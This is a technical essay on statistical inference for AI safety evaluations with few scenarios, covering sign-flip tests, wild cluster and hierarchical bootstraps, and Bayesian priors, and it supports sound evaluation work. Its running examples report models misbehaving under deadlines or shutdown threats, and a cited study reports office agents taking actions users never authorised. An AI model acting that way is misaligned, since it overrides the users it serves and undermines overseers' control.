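All these intervals are for scenarios in general. For the average change in these six scenarios alone, only rollout noise matters. The standard error is then 2.2 points and the interval runs from 2 to 11 points, so the increase in these six scenarios is clearly real. The standard error for scenarios in general is 2.69 points, so rollout noise accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the six changes. More rollouts would therefore help much more here than they did with the average rate. With unlimited rollouts, the standard error for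 scenarios in general would fall to about 1.6 points.

### Few scenarios allow few p-values

The number of scenarios limits the possible p-values, and adding rollouts doesn't change that. G scenarios have 2ᴳ patterns of signs, but flipping every sign in a pattern gives an equally extreme t statistic, so a two-sided test has at most 2ᴳ⁻¹ possible p-values.

| Scenarios | Possible p-values | Smallest p-value |
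|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 128 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.002 |

With five scenarios, the test can't give a significant result at the 5% level, even if the deadline raises the rate by 50 points in all of them. With six, it can only if all the changes have the same direction. In the example, the one decrease of 3 points rules out significance however large the increases are. The p-value would still be 4/64 if the rate had risen by 30 points in each of the other five scenarios. A scenario with no change has the same effect, because flipping the sign of a zero does nothing, so the smallest possible p-value doubles. A scenario in which the model never misbehaves under either condition therefore doesn't help reach significance.

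These limits apply only if ties count, and analysts have handled ties differently. Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, considers an analyst who draws 999 artificial data sets at random with five clusters. Only 32 different data sets are possible, so the real t statistic will recur many times. If it occupies places 70 to 100 in the sorted list, the two-sided p-value could be anything from 0.14 to 0.20.

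According to Webb, Cameron and colleagues took the midpoint of such ranges, which made the bootstrap look more reliable than it is with very few groups. With midpoints, the most extreme of the 16 possible results gets a p-value of about 0.03, so a 5% test should reject roughly once in 16 times, close to the 5.4% they reported for five groups. If they had counted ties, the test could never have rejected.

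Leaving ties out is worse, because if all five changes have the same direction, no pattern of signs is strictly more extreme than the real one and the p-value is zero. Even two scenarios that agree would give a p-value of zero. Roodman and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that boottest did not count ties, although they described counting them as the most conservative choice. An evaluator with fewer than about ten scenarios should check how the software treats ties, or list the sign patterns directly. With 12 scenarios, counting the real data and their mirror image adds only 0.0005 to the p-value, which is too little to matter.

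### Webb's six-point weights

Webb's remedy is to multiply each cluster's residuals by one of six numbers instead of two. The weights are ±√(3/2), ±1 and ±√(1/2), or about ±1.22, ±1 and ±0.71, and each of the six has a probability of one sixth. Like random signs, they average zero and have a variance of 1, so the artificial residuals have the right spread on average. But five clusters allow 6⁵ = 7,776 artificial data sets instead of 32, and six allow 46,656. Roodman and colleagues prefer these weights when there are fewer than 10 or perhaps 12 clusters.

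With Webb's weights, a test on five scenarios can reach the 5% level. If all five real changes are increases, one artificial data set in 16 still has five changes with the same sign. But the weights make some of these changes larger and others smaller, which often lowers the t statistic below that of the real data. Fewer than one artificial data set in 16 therefore matches the real t statistic.

The artificial data sets are still built from the same five changes, so the extra precision does not come from extra evidence. The p-value now also depends partly on a choice of weights that has nothing to do with the experiment. The procedure is no longer a sign-flip test, so it is not guaranteed to be exact under symmetry, and Canay and colleagues' theory for small numbers of clusters does not cover it either. Webb's weights are probably a sensible choice for a regression with seven or eight scenarios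 of different sizes. For a simple paired comparison, the exact p-value is easier to defend, even if it is coarse.

An older set of weights by Enno Mammen preserves the skew of the residuals but performs poorly with few clusters. In simulations by Canay and colleagues with six clusters and an intended false-positive rate of 10%, the actual rate with these weights was 13% for tests using plain estimates and 5% for tests using t statistics.

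### When few scenarios have the condition

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps the false-positive rate close to the intended level even when clusters differ greatly in size, provided there are enough of them. MacKinnon and Webb (2017), in *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Wildly Different Cluster Sizes*, simulated 50 clusters sized in proportion to the populations of US states, so the largest was about sixty times the size of the smallest. When the intended rate was 5%, the ordinary cluster-robust test had a false-positive rate of 5.7% to 10.7%, depending on how strongly observations in a cluster were correlated, while the bootstrap's rate stayed between 5.0% and 5.3%.

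The wild cluster bootstrap is unreliable when only one or two clusters have the condition, for much the same reason as the cluster-robust standard error. The regression fits a lone treated cluster exactly. *The Subcluster Wild Bootstrap for Few (Treated) Clusters* (MacKinnon and Webb, 2016) explains that the restricted version then rejects far too rarely and the unrestricted version far too often.

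The earlier example where only the scenario with the 70% rate includes a shutdown threat shows both failures. Its estimated effect is 55 points, with a t statistic of 8.2. In the restricted version, the threat scenario has an average residual of 46 points, because its rate is 46 points above the overall average. Every artificial data set therefore places the threat scenario 46 points above or below that average, which produces a large artificial effect. All 64 artificial t statistics are more than 5 away from zero, and ten are at least as extreme as 8.2, so the p-value is 0.16 even though the data look striking.

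In the unrestricted version, the residuals of the threat scenario add up to zero, so flipping their signs doesn't change the estimate. Only the five control scenarios vary, and no artificial t statistic is further from zero than 3.8, so the p-value is zero. A t-test that assumes equal variability for scenarios with and without a threat gives about 0.03. An analyst who ran only one version of the bootstrap might not notice the problem, which is a good reason to run both. MacKinnon and colleagues also suggest plotting the artificial t statistics, which often form two separate humps, one on each side of zero, when there is only one treated cluster.

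MacKinnon and Webb propose flipping residuals in groups smaller than the clusters, or even one observation at a time, while still using the cluster-robust standard error. Flipping each of the threat scenario's 100 rollouts separately gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible sign patterns instead of two. In their simulations, this often worked very well with a single treated cluster if all clusters were the same size. The theory allows some clusters to be more variable than others, but it assumes that the covariances within every cluster have the same pattern and differ only in scale. This is a strong assumption for safety scenarios, because the variation among 100 rollouts of one threat scenario is little evidence of how much another threat scenario would differ from it.

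### Canay, Santos and Shaikh's conditions

Most of the theory behind the wild cluster bootstrap assumes that the number of clusters grows without limit, yet researchers use the method because they have few clusters. Canay and colleagues instead keep the number of clusters fixed and let the number of observations in each cluster grow, which is a much better match for an experiment with six scenarios and many rollouts of each.

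They prove that the test is valid in this setting if the analyst imposes the null, uses random signs and compares plain estimates instead of t statistics. With t statistics, the false-positive rate can exceed the intended level by at most 1/2ᴳ⁻¹, where G is the number of clusters. That is 3.1 percentage points with six clusters and 0.8 with eight. They still recommend t statistics unless there are so few clusters that this excess matters, because t statistics have better properties when there are many clusters.

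The proof also requires several conditions on the data:

- Dependence within a cluster must be weak enough for its averages to become normal as it grows. A shift that affects a whole scenario violates this, but giving each scenario its own baseline in the regression removes the shift.
- No cluster may be vanishingly small compared with the others.
- The feature under test must vary in a similar way within every cluster, after accounting for the other features. Running half of each scenario's rollouts with the deadline satisfies this. If some scenarios have the deadline in all their rollouts and others in none, the condition is hard to meet.
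- The true effect must be the same in every cluster.

The last condition rarely holds in safety experiments, since a deadline will probably matter more in some scenarios than in others. For a claim about scenarios in general, researchers therefore have to justify the test by the symmetry of the changes, as in the six-scenario example, rather than by this theorem.

Their simulations show how much the third condition matters. The table gives false-positive rates for six clusters of 50 observations. The intended rate was 10%.

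| Simulated data | Plain estimates | t statistics |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, own baseline for each cluster | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| One feature, common baseline | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| Three features that vary differently in each cluster, own baselines | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| Three features that vary differently in each cluster, common baseline | 32.4% | 14.5% |

Comparing t statistics gives much more protection when the conditions fail, and separate baselines help with both kinds of test.

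Canay and colleagues also reanalysed a study of China's Great Famine that used data from 19 provinces. In one analysis, adding separate baselines for the provinces raised the bootstrap p-values for the relationship between food production and deaths in famine years from 0.07 to 0.32 with plain estimates and 0.35 with t statistics. They checked the third condition by comparing how the features varied in different provinces. One measure of this variation was more than 80 times as large in Beijing as in Tianjin, so they advise caution even about the new p-values. When clusters differ this much, they recommend methods that start from a separate estimate for each cluster. In a paired safety experiment, that means flipping the signs of the scenario changes directly.

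*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the bootstrap with random signs gives wrong answers, even with unlimited clusters, if the cluster totals are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. This can't happen when every scenario has the same number of yes-or-no rollouts, because each scenario's total then has a fixed maximum.

### Yes-or-no outcomes and the score bootstrap

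Each rollout's real outcome is 0 or 1, but flipping the residuals produces artificial outcomes with other values. In scenario 4, where the second fit predicts 0.28, a misbehaving rollout has a residual of 0.72, so its artificial outcome after a flip is 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44. A harmless rollout's becomes 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56. These values are meaningless for individual rollouts, but they aren't a problem in a linear regression, because the test depends only on scenario totals.

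Logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, can't use an outcome of −0.44. The score bootstrap, which Patrick Kline and Andres Santos proposed in 2012, avoids artificial outcomes. A scenario's score is the slope of its log-likelihood when the effect is zero, and it measures how strongly the scenario's rollouts pull the estimated effect up or down. The analyst fits the model once with the null imposed, calculates one score per scenario, and then flips the signs of the scores without refitting the model.

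For the deadline experiment, each score is the number of misbehaving rollouts with the deadline minus the number that the null model predicts. In scenario 4 this is 34 − 28 = 6. The six scores are 1, 2.5, 4, 6, 7.5 and −1.5, each half the scenario's change in percentage points. If the test statistic for the real data is also computed from the scores, flipping their signs gives the same p-value as before, 6/64.

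The two methods can differ in less balanced experiments. Canay and colleagues show that the false-positive rate of the score bootstrap exceeds the intended rate by at most 1/2ᴳ⁻¹, again for large clusters that satisfy similar conditions. The program boottest can run the score bootstrap for logistic regression, but MacKinnon and colleagues caution that little is known about how well bootstrap methods for such models work in samples of realistic size. With only a few scenarios, an evaluator is probably better off analyzing the scenario changes directly or using a linear regression, since both give results that are easier to interpret than log-odds.

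### A language-model study with 22 clusters

In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) used the wild cluster bootstrap to check their main result. They asked eight language models who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks, such as engineering or cooking, in four countries. They also had the models write scripts and other media about a person performing each task, and recorded the protagonist's gender. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the media were 0.72 points more male than the direct answers.

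Kazemi and colleagues analysed 37,707 responses but clustered by task, so the uncertainty depended on 22 clusters. All 22 tasks appeared in both conditions, which is the favourable design. The t statistic was −3.69, which gave a p-value of 0.0002 under the normal curve. The bootstrap p-value was 0.0018, using random signs and 4,999 repetitions, with the null imposed and ties counted.

The p-value is about eight times as large, but the conclusion is the same. Using a t distribution with 21 degrees of freedom, which gives about 0.0014, accounts for most of the increase. The bootstrap figure is slightly noisy because 0.0018 corresponds to only nine of the 4,999 artificial data sets. With 22 clusters, there are enough sign patterns that more repetitions would have made the estimate more precise.

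The correction mattered more in a second analysis. The direct answers used a five-point scale, while the protagonists' gender had only three possible scores, so Kazemi and colleagues reduced the direct answers to three points. The difference shrank to 0.54 points, with a p-value of 0.044 from the normal curve and 0.053 from the bootstrap. They reported both values and described the result as only marginally distinguishable from zero. The t distribution would have given about 0.057. Because the analysis clusters by task, these p-values account for the uncertainty in generalising to other tasks, but not for the uncertainty in generalising from these eight models to others.

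## Resampling scenarios and rollouts with the hierarchical bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap tests whether an effect in a regression is zero. Researchers often report other quantities from evaluations, such as a median, a ratio of two rates, or the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The hierarchical bootstrap can give confidence intervals for most of these, because it only requires recalculating the quantity on resampled data. With six scenarios, however, its intervals are much too narrow.

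### The procedure

For six scenarios with 100 rollouts each, the steps are:

1. Draw six scenarios at random, with replacement, from the original six. Some will usually appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn scenario, draw 100 rollouts with replacement from its own 100. A scenario that appears twice gets two separate draws of rollouts.
3. Calculate the average rate, or whatever else the evaluation reports, from this artificial data set.
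4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times and sort the results. The 2.5% and 97.5% percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

Skipping step 2 gives the pairs cluster bootstrap, in which each drawn scenario keeps its original rollouts. Without step 1, all six scenarios appear in every artificial data set and only their rollouts vary.

| What is resampled | Standard deviation of the resampled averages (points) | 95% interval |
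|---|---|---|
| Rollouts within the six scenarios | 1.4 | 21–27% |
| Scenarios | 9.8 | 7–45% |
| Scenarios, then rollouts | 9.9 | 7–45% |

Resampling only the rollouts gives an interval for these six scenarios, which matches the earlier interval for that claim. It does not support a claim about other scenarios. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, resamples clusters and never single rows, because a bootstrap over correlated rows understates the variance just as a test on those rows does.

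*Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) advises analysts to resample data in the same way it was originally sampled. If researchers picked schools at random and observed every student in them, the analyst should resample only the schools. If they also picked the students at random, the analyst should resample both. Resampling both scenarios and rollouts counts some of the noise twice, even though this rule seems to favour it because both are samples.

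### Counting rollout noise twice

A scenario's observed rate differs from the average partly because its true rate differs and partly because of luck in its 100 rollouts. The variance of the observed rates is therefore already τ² + σ²/m, the variance between true rates plus rollout noise. Step 1 reproduces all of this, and step 2 then adds rollout noise again. With many scenarios, the variance of the resampled averages is roughly

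(τ² + 2σ²/m)/G

instead of (τ² + σ²/m)/G. Davison and Hinkley discuss this problem in their 1997 textbook on the bootstrap. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (2017) deals with a related one by shrinking the cluster averages before resampling them.

The extra term is small when each scenario has many rollouts. In the six-scenario example, σ²/m is 0.00125 and τ² is 0.0685, so counting the noise twice adds less than 2% to the variance. With 10 rollouts per scenario, it would add about 15%. In the worst case, where the scenarios don't differ at all, the variance doubles and the interval is about 1.4 times as wide as it should be.

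Rollout noise can be large even with a hundred rollouts. In the deadline experiment, it accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the six changes. Resampling only scenarios gives the average change a standard deviation of 2.5 points, close to the ordinary standard error of 2.7. Resampling rollouts as well raises the standard deviation to 3.3, which overestimates the uncertainty. Resampling only scenarios is simpler and avoids this overestimate, so it seems the better default when an evaluator wants to generalise to new scenarios.

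### Why few scenarios make the interval too narrow

For a plain average, resampling scenarios reproduces the uncorrected cluster-robust standard error, which is √((G − 1)/G) times the usual one, here 9.8 points instead of 10.8. The percentiles also behave roughly like those of a normal curve, so they lie about 1.96 standard deviations from the average, whereas the t distribution with five degrees of freedom requires 2.57. Compared with the t interval, the width is

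(1.96/2.57) × √(5/6) ≈ 0.70

| Scenarios | Width compared with the t interval | Coverage if scenario rates are normal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 6 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |
| 47 | 96% | 94% |

With three scenarios, the 95% interval from resampling scenarios always runs from the lowest observed rate to the highest. This is because one resample in 27 contains only the scenario with the lowest rate, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, and the same is true of the highest. If scenario rates are symmetric around the true average, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, and the interval then misses the true average.

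Running more resamples does not help. Six scenarios allow only 462 distinct combinations, and none contains a rate the evaluator has not already seen. About a third of resamples, (5/6)⁶, leave out the scenario with the 70% rate. These average 14.8%, and the rest average 28.6%. If every rollout were clean, the interval would again be a single point at zero.

The interval's narrowness can change a conclusion. Resampling the six changes in the deadline experiment by scenario gives an interval of about 2 to 11 points, and only 0.4% of resamples show no increase. An evaluator would call this a clear effect, but the t-test gave a p-value of 0.061 and the sign-flip test gave 0.094.

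### Neurons, birds and flies

Neuroscientists often record many neurons in each of a few animals, so they face the same problem. In *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020) recommended resampling subjects and then neurons within each subject, 10,000 times. They simulated 1,000 subjects, gave each its own shift in firing rate, and split them at random into two groups. A test that treated every neuron as independent found a false difference in about 46% of experiments with 10 neurons per subject and in almost 96% with 3,000. The hierarchical bootstrap's false-positive rate stayed close to 5%.

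Removing the shifts made all neurons independent. The bootstrap's error bars then became 1.4 times too large, and its false-positive rate fell to 0.66%, close to the 0.56% that counting the noise exactly twice would produce.

With 500 subjects in each group, these simulations could not show the few-clusters problem. Saravanan and colleagues ran others with 1 to 16 subjects per group. With one subject per group, the bootstrap can only resample neurons, and its false-positive rate was around 80% or more, the same as when all neurons were treated as independent. The rate fell towards 5% as they added subjects. They also found that the bootstrap detected real differences more often than a t-test on subject averages, especially with few subjects. Part of that advantage probably comes from the bootstrap's narrow intervals, since a test that rejects true null hypotheses too often will also reject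 false ones more often.

One of their real examples had six experimental and six control flies, with 30 trials per fly. Tests on per-fly averages found no significant change in behaviour when researchers activated certain neurons with light. The hierarchical bootstrap found an increase in head grooming, which was also visible on video. The video makes the effect credible, but it doesn't show that a bootstrap over six flies per group has the intended error rate.

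Their reanalysis of an earlier study from their own laboratory is a better argument for resampling at the top level. The experimenters had altered the pitch at which songbirds heard one of their own syllables, and reported that the pitch of other syllable types shifted the opposite way. In the reanalysis, the p-value was 4 × 10⁻¹²⁵ when they treated every repetition as independent and 0.053 when they averaged by syllable. When they resampled birds first, the effect was not close to significant.

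### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, used the hierarchical bootstrap for a quantity with no convenient standard error in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled humans. The researchers ran each model about eight times on each of 170 tasks, fitted a curve for success against task length, and read off where it crossed 50%. Because similar tasks belong to the same family, each of the 10,000 bootstrap samples resampled families, then tasks within families, then runs within tasks. The researchers estimated that the horizon of frontier models had doubled every 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240 days.

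The horizon of a single model was much less certain than the trend. Kwa and colleagues explain that sampling unusually hard tasks lowers the estimates for all models together, so it affects the trend less than any one horizon. METR (2026) later described the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

Adding long tasks made the horizon estimates much more precise. When METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the number that take humans at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon shrank from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes. The suite's roughly 80 families are enough clusters in total, but a strong model's horizon depends mostly on the longest tasks. The number of relevant families may therefore be far smaller, and the interval may still be too narrow.

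The third stage, which resamples a model's runs on each task, probably adds little, because those runs usually have the same result and resampling identical results changes nothing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent under METR's fitted curve. Resampling tasks within families could matter more, because it counts the variation between similar tasks twice and may make the intervals somewhat too wide.

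The difference between fixed and new tasks also mattered when METR moved its evaluations to different software and checked whether this changed the results. All five models it compared on the same tasks had new horizons inside their old intervals. But METR noted that those intervals overstated the variation from rerunning the models on the same tasks, because they also allowed for a different set of tasks. Comparing scores task by task showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

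An interval also leaves out any source of uncertainty that the analyst doesn't resample. METR treats human completion times as known exactly. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in those times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals for horizons widened by 14%.

### Resampling 47 templates instead of 201 tasks

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether AI agents doing office work take actions the user didn't authorise, such as emailing the wrong person. The researchers ran 11 models once on each of 201 tasks. They had made these tasks from 47 templates by varying names, details and wording, so they resampled the templates. Overall, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised action.

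Ambiguous requests were the main problem. Their rate was 30.3 points higher than the rate for other tasks, with an interval of 9.7 to 53.1 points. Treating all 2,211 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 26 to 35 points. Only 11 of the 47 templates contain ambiguous requests, so even the wider interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

The intervals may cover more than the paper states. It says they reflect the choice of templates and not the variation between repeated runs, but each template's observed rate already includes random variation from its single runs. For a claim about templates in general, the intervals therefore cover that variation too, although they can't show how much of the total variation comes from it.

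When comparing two models, the researchers used the same resampled templates for both. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) likewise used the same draws for all models and conditions in *MISLEADQA*, a test of how misleading context affects answers. The earlier comparison of two models on six scenarios shows why. Resampling the scenarios jointly gives the five-point difference a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Resampling them separately for each model gives about 15, because one model may then get the easy scenarios and the other the hard ones. Wang, Chu and colleagues also repeated their analysis with 132 coarser groups in place of 489 clusters, a sensible check when it is unclear which items are related.

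### Repairing the interval

The hierarchical bootstrap is easy to program, makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and extends to any number of levels. But for a plain average over six scenarios, the t interval is simpler and more reliable. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated quantities, though not for all of them. For example, if an evaluator reports the highest rate in any scenario, no resample can exceed 70%, so the upper limit will be 70% regardless of what the rates in other scenarios might be.

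One repair is the studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap-t. For each resample, the evaluator subtracts the original average from the resampled one and divides by the resample's own standard error to get a t statistic. The percentiles of these t statistics replace −1.96 and 1.96 as the critical values. Cameron and colleagues explain that the error in the method's false-positive rate shrinks faster as clusters are added, because the distribution of a t statistic depends less on unknown features of the data. In their simulations with five clusters, the bootstrap-t produced about half as many false positives as the ordinary pairs bootstrap.

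In the six-scenario example, the percentiles are −5.2 and 1.9. Resamples with a low average usually lack the 70% scenario, so they also have a small standard error and a large negative t statistic. The interval becomes

24 − 1.9 × 10.8 to 24 + 5.2 × 10.8, or about 4% to 80%

This is far wider than the t interval, especially at the top, as expected when one scenario in six has a very high rate. But the upper limit is fragile. About 1.6% of resamples contain only the three lowest scenarios, and all of these have t statistics below −8. If they had made up more than 2.5% of resamples, the upper limit would have exceeded 100%. The method also needs a standard error for every resample, which is inconvenient for a metric like a time horizon.

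Another version, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, shifts the percentiles to allow for bias and skew. *Multimodal measures of spontaneous brain activity reveal both common and divergent patterns* uses it with ten animals and describes it as particularly effective for relatively small samples. But Cameron and colleagues cite simulations with skewed data and few clusters in which BCa intervals missed the true value even more often than conventional cluster-robust intervals did.

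A cruder repair is to stretch the percentile interval by the factor that the narrowness calculation supplies. With t as the multiplier for G − 1 degrees of freedom, each limit's distance from the estimate is multiplied by

(t/1.96) × √(G/(G − 1))

This factor is 1.44 for six scenarios, 1.58 for five and 2.69 for three. It widens the interval from 7–45% to one running from just below zero to 54%, which is close to the t interval but keeps a little of the skew. The factor is exact only for averages of normal data, but an approximate correction is better than an interval known to be 30% too narrow.

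For complicated quantities, the jackknife standard error described earlier, with the t multiplier, is often easier to use than the bootstrap. With six scenarios, the jackknife takes six recalculations, while the bootstrap takes 10,000. *Refined Inference for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Non-Negligible Second-Order Remainders* (2026) shows that, under suitable conditions, the jackknife and bootstrap variances agree in large samples.

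### Leaving out one scenario at a time

An evaluator can also publish the jackknife results next to the interval. In the deadline experiment, the average increase is 6.5 points with all six scenarios and between 4.8 and 8.4 with any one left out, so no single scenario determines its direction. Leaving out the scenario where misbehaviour fell does change its significance, lowering the t-test's p-value from 0.061 to 0.023. An evaluator who reported only the lower p-value would be choosing scenarios by their results.

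In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 4.1% of runs that completed an unambiguous task also included an unauthorised action. Leaving out one template at a time gives 3.5% to 4.2%, and leaving out one model at a time gives 3.1% to 4.4%. These ranges are not confidence intervals, because leaving out one of 47 templates would rarely change an average much, even if a new set of templates would. The bootstrap interval for the same figure is wider, from 2.2% to 6.4%.

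When several scenarios share a source, leaving them out together is more informative than leaving them out one at a time. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of its suite, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Most models' time horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. METR traced the Opus 4.6 drop almost entirely to five machine-learning tasks on which the model had done unusually well.

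## Fitting a Bayesian hierarchical model

The bootstrap can only reuse the six observed rates. A Bayesian hierarchical model treats them as draws from a larger population and estimates its distribution. The model's intervals had about the right coverage in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, but with six scenarios their width depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about τ, the between-scenario standard deviation.

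### Two ways to write the model

Each scenario j has its own true rate of misbehavior, pⱼ. The number of misbehaving rollouts, yⱼ out of m, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The true rates come from a population with a mean and a standard deviation τ. Both are unknown, so the analyst gives each a prior, a distribution describing how plausible its possible values are before the experiment. Combining the priors with the data gives the posterior, which describes how plausible those values are after the experiment.

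A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, covers two ways to describe the population. The logit-normal version assumes that the scenarios' log-odds follow a normal curve:

yⱼ ~ Binomial(m, pⱼ)

ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Log-odds can take any value, so this version never produces a rate below 0% or above 100%. But τ is now in units of log-odds, which few people can judge by eye. The table converts τ into rates for a population whose median scenario has a rate of 24%.

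| τ in log-odds | Range containing 95% of scenario rates |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21–28% |
| 0.5 | 11–46% |
| 1 | 4–69% |
| 2 | 1–94% |

In the six-scenario example, μ is roughly −1.9 and τ roughly 2. This estimate adds half a misbehaving rollout and half a harmless one to every scenario, because the scenario with no misbehaviour would otherwise have log-odds of minus infinity. Converting −1.9 back to a rate gives 13%, which is the rate of the median scenario. The population mean is about 23%, because a few scenarios with high rates pull it up. Reporting the converted μ as the average rate would understate the average by almost half.

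The beta-binomial version avoids this problem by describing the rates directly:

yⱼ ~ Binomial(m, pⱼ)

pⱼ ~ Beta(φκ, (1 − φ)κ)

Here φ is the population mean and κ measures how similar the scenarios are. The variance between scenarios is φ(1 − φ)/(κ + 1), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(κ + 1). Matching the example's mean of 24% and τ of 26 points gives κ ≈ 1.7 and an intraclass correlation of 0.38, as before. Half of the scenarios in this population have rates below about 14%, but one in 40 has a rate above 88%.

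### Partial pooling

An evaluator could estimate each scenario's rate from its own rollouts alone, or assume that all scenarios share the overall average. The hierarchical model takes a position between these two, called partial pooling. If rollout noise is roughly normal, the estimate for a scenario is

w × (its observed rate) + (1 − w) × (population mean), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/m)

An extreme observed rate is partly luck, so the model pulls it towards the mean. The pull is stronger when the scenario has few rollouts or when τ is small. With a τ of 26 points and 100 rollouts, w is 0.98 and the estimate for the scenario with a 70% rate becomes 69%. With only ten rollouts and the same observed rate, w is 0.85 and the estimate is 63%.

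In the beta-binomial version, the estimate is (φκ + y)/(κ + m), as if the evaluator had seen κ extra rollouts with misbehaviour at the average rate. For the scenario with no misbehaviour in 100 rollouts, this gives 0.4% instead of zero. The interval runs from 0 to 2.2%, compared with 0 to 3.6% under a flat prior. It is narrower because very low rates appear to be common in the other scenarios. This calculation treats φ and κ as known, whereas a full Bayesian analysis would account for uncertainty in them.

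Partial pooling is most useful when there are many scenarios with few rollouts each. With six scenarios and 100 rollouts each, it barely changes each scenario's estimate, and the hard part is estimating the population parameters.

### How the prior on τ determines the interval

A fitted model can estimate the rate in a tested scenario, the population mean, or the rate in a new scenario, and the prior affects these estimates to very different degrees.

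The dependence is easiest to see in a normal approximation that ignores rollout noise, which makes up less than 2% of the variance in the six observed rates. Every row of this table uses a flat prior on the population mean, and the last column is cut off at 0 and 100%.

| Prior on τ | 95% interval for τ (points) | Population mean | New scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/τ | 16–65 | 24 ± 28% | 0–97% |
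| Flat, no upper limit | 18–85 | 24 ± 33% | 0–100% |
| Flat up to 50 points | 17–48 | 24 ± 26% | 0–94% |
| Fixed at 5 points | 5 | 24 ± 4% | 13–35% |

The prior proportional to 1/τ reproduces the t interval with five degrees of freedom. The flat prior gives more weight to large values of τ, so it widens the interval. It also puts about 15% of the posterior probability on values of τ above 50 points, which are impossible because the standard deviation of rates between 0 and 100% can't exceed 50 points. Removing the impossible values narrows the interval for the mean from ± 33 to ± 26 points without adding any data.

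Fixing τ at 5 points makes the interval about one-seventh as wide as the t interval. Five of the six observed rates lie outside the 13–35% range predicted for a new scenario, so the data contradict this choice even if the model behaved consistently in earlier experiments. Such a small τ would also distort the estimates for the tested scenarios, pulling the one with a rate of 70% down to about 55% despite its 100 rollouts.

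Under each of the other three priors, a new scenario's rate could be almost anything. Using any of them would change the estimates for the tested scenarios by only a point or so, because those scenarios have plenty of rollouts.

### Why a flat prior needs three scenarios

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains which priors work when there are few groups. Suppose again that rollout noise is negligible and that the population mean has a flat prior. If S is the sum of the squared distances of the G observed rates from their average, the likelihood of τ (how well each value of τ explains the data) is proportional to

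τ^(−(G − 1)) × exp(−S/(2τ²))

For very large τ, the second factor is close to 1 and the likelihood falls like 1/τ^(G − 1). A flat prior on τ leaves that tail unchanged, and the posterior is a probability distribution only if the total area under the curve is finite. The area is infinite with two scenarios, where the tail falls like 1/τ, but finite with three, where it falls like 1/τ². A flat prior on the variance τ² needs at least four scenarios, because it puts more weight on large values of τ than a flat prior on τ does.

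The posterior therefore exists only with at least three scenarios, and three are too few to give useful answers. On the log-odds scale, a scenario in which the model misbehaves in none or all of the runs doesn't count towards the three, because its log-odds could be arbitrarily extreme. If an evaluator has five scenarios and the model never misbehaves in three of them, only the other two limit τ from above.

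The prior proportional to 1/τ has the opposite problem. Once the model includes rollout noise, the likelihood no longer drops to zero as τ approaches zero, because noise alone could in principle explain any differences between scenarios. The area under 1/τ near zero is infinite, so the posterior doesn't exist. This happens even in the six-scenario example, where the data make a τ of zero very implausible. The first row of the table works only because the approximation ignores rollout noise.

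Analysts long avoided this failure with an inverse-gamma prior on τ², often with both parameters set to 0.001. Gelman shows that this prior is much more influential than it looks. One data set contains the estimated effects of coaching programmes for the SAT, an American university admissions test, in eight schools. With a flat prior, the posterior for the standard deviation between schools is spread over values up to about 20 points, with a thin tail beyond. An inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 1 forces most of the posterior between 0.5 and 5 points, where all values fit the data about equally well. Setting the parameters to 0.001 distorts the posterior even more.

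When Gelman kept only three of the schools, the flat prior failed too. The posterior had a long tail of standard deviations far above 100 points, which he considered a realistic upper limit. A half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and declines slowly, removed most of this tail. He gave it a scale of 25 points, slightly above the standard deviation he expected. He recommended starting with a flat prior on the standard deviation, and using a weakly informative one such as the half-Cauchy when there are fewer than about five groups.

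His advice later changed. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, describes moving away from flat priors and now favouring a half-normal with a scale of 1. A half-normal is the right half of a normal curve centred on zero, and its tail falls much faster than a half-Cauchy's. On the log-odds scale, this prior gives τ only a 5% chance of exceeding 2, and the estimate in the six-scenario example is roughly 2. The prior may therefore be slightly too tight for safety scenarios, whose rates often vary enormously.

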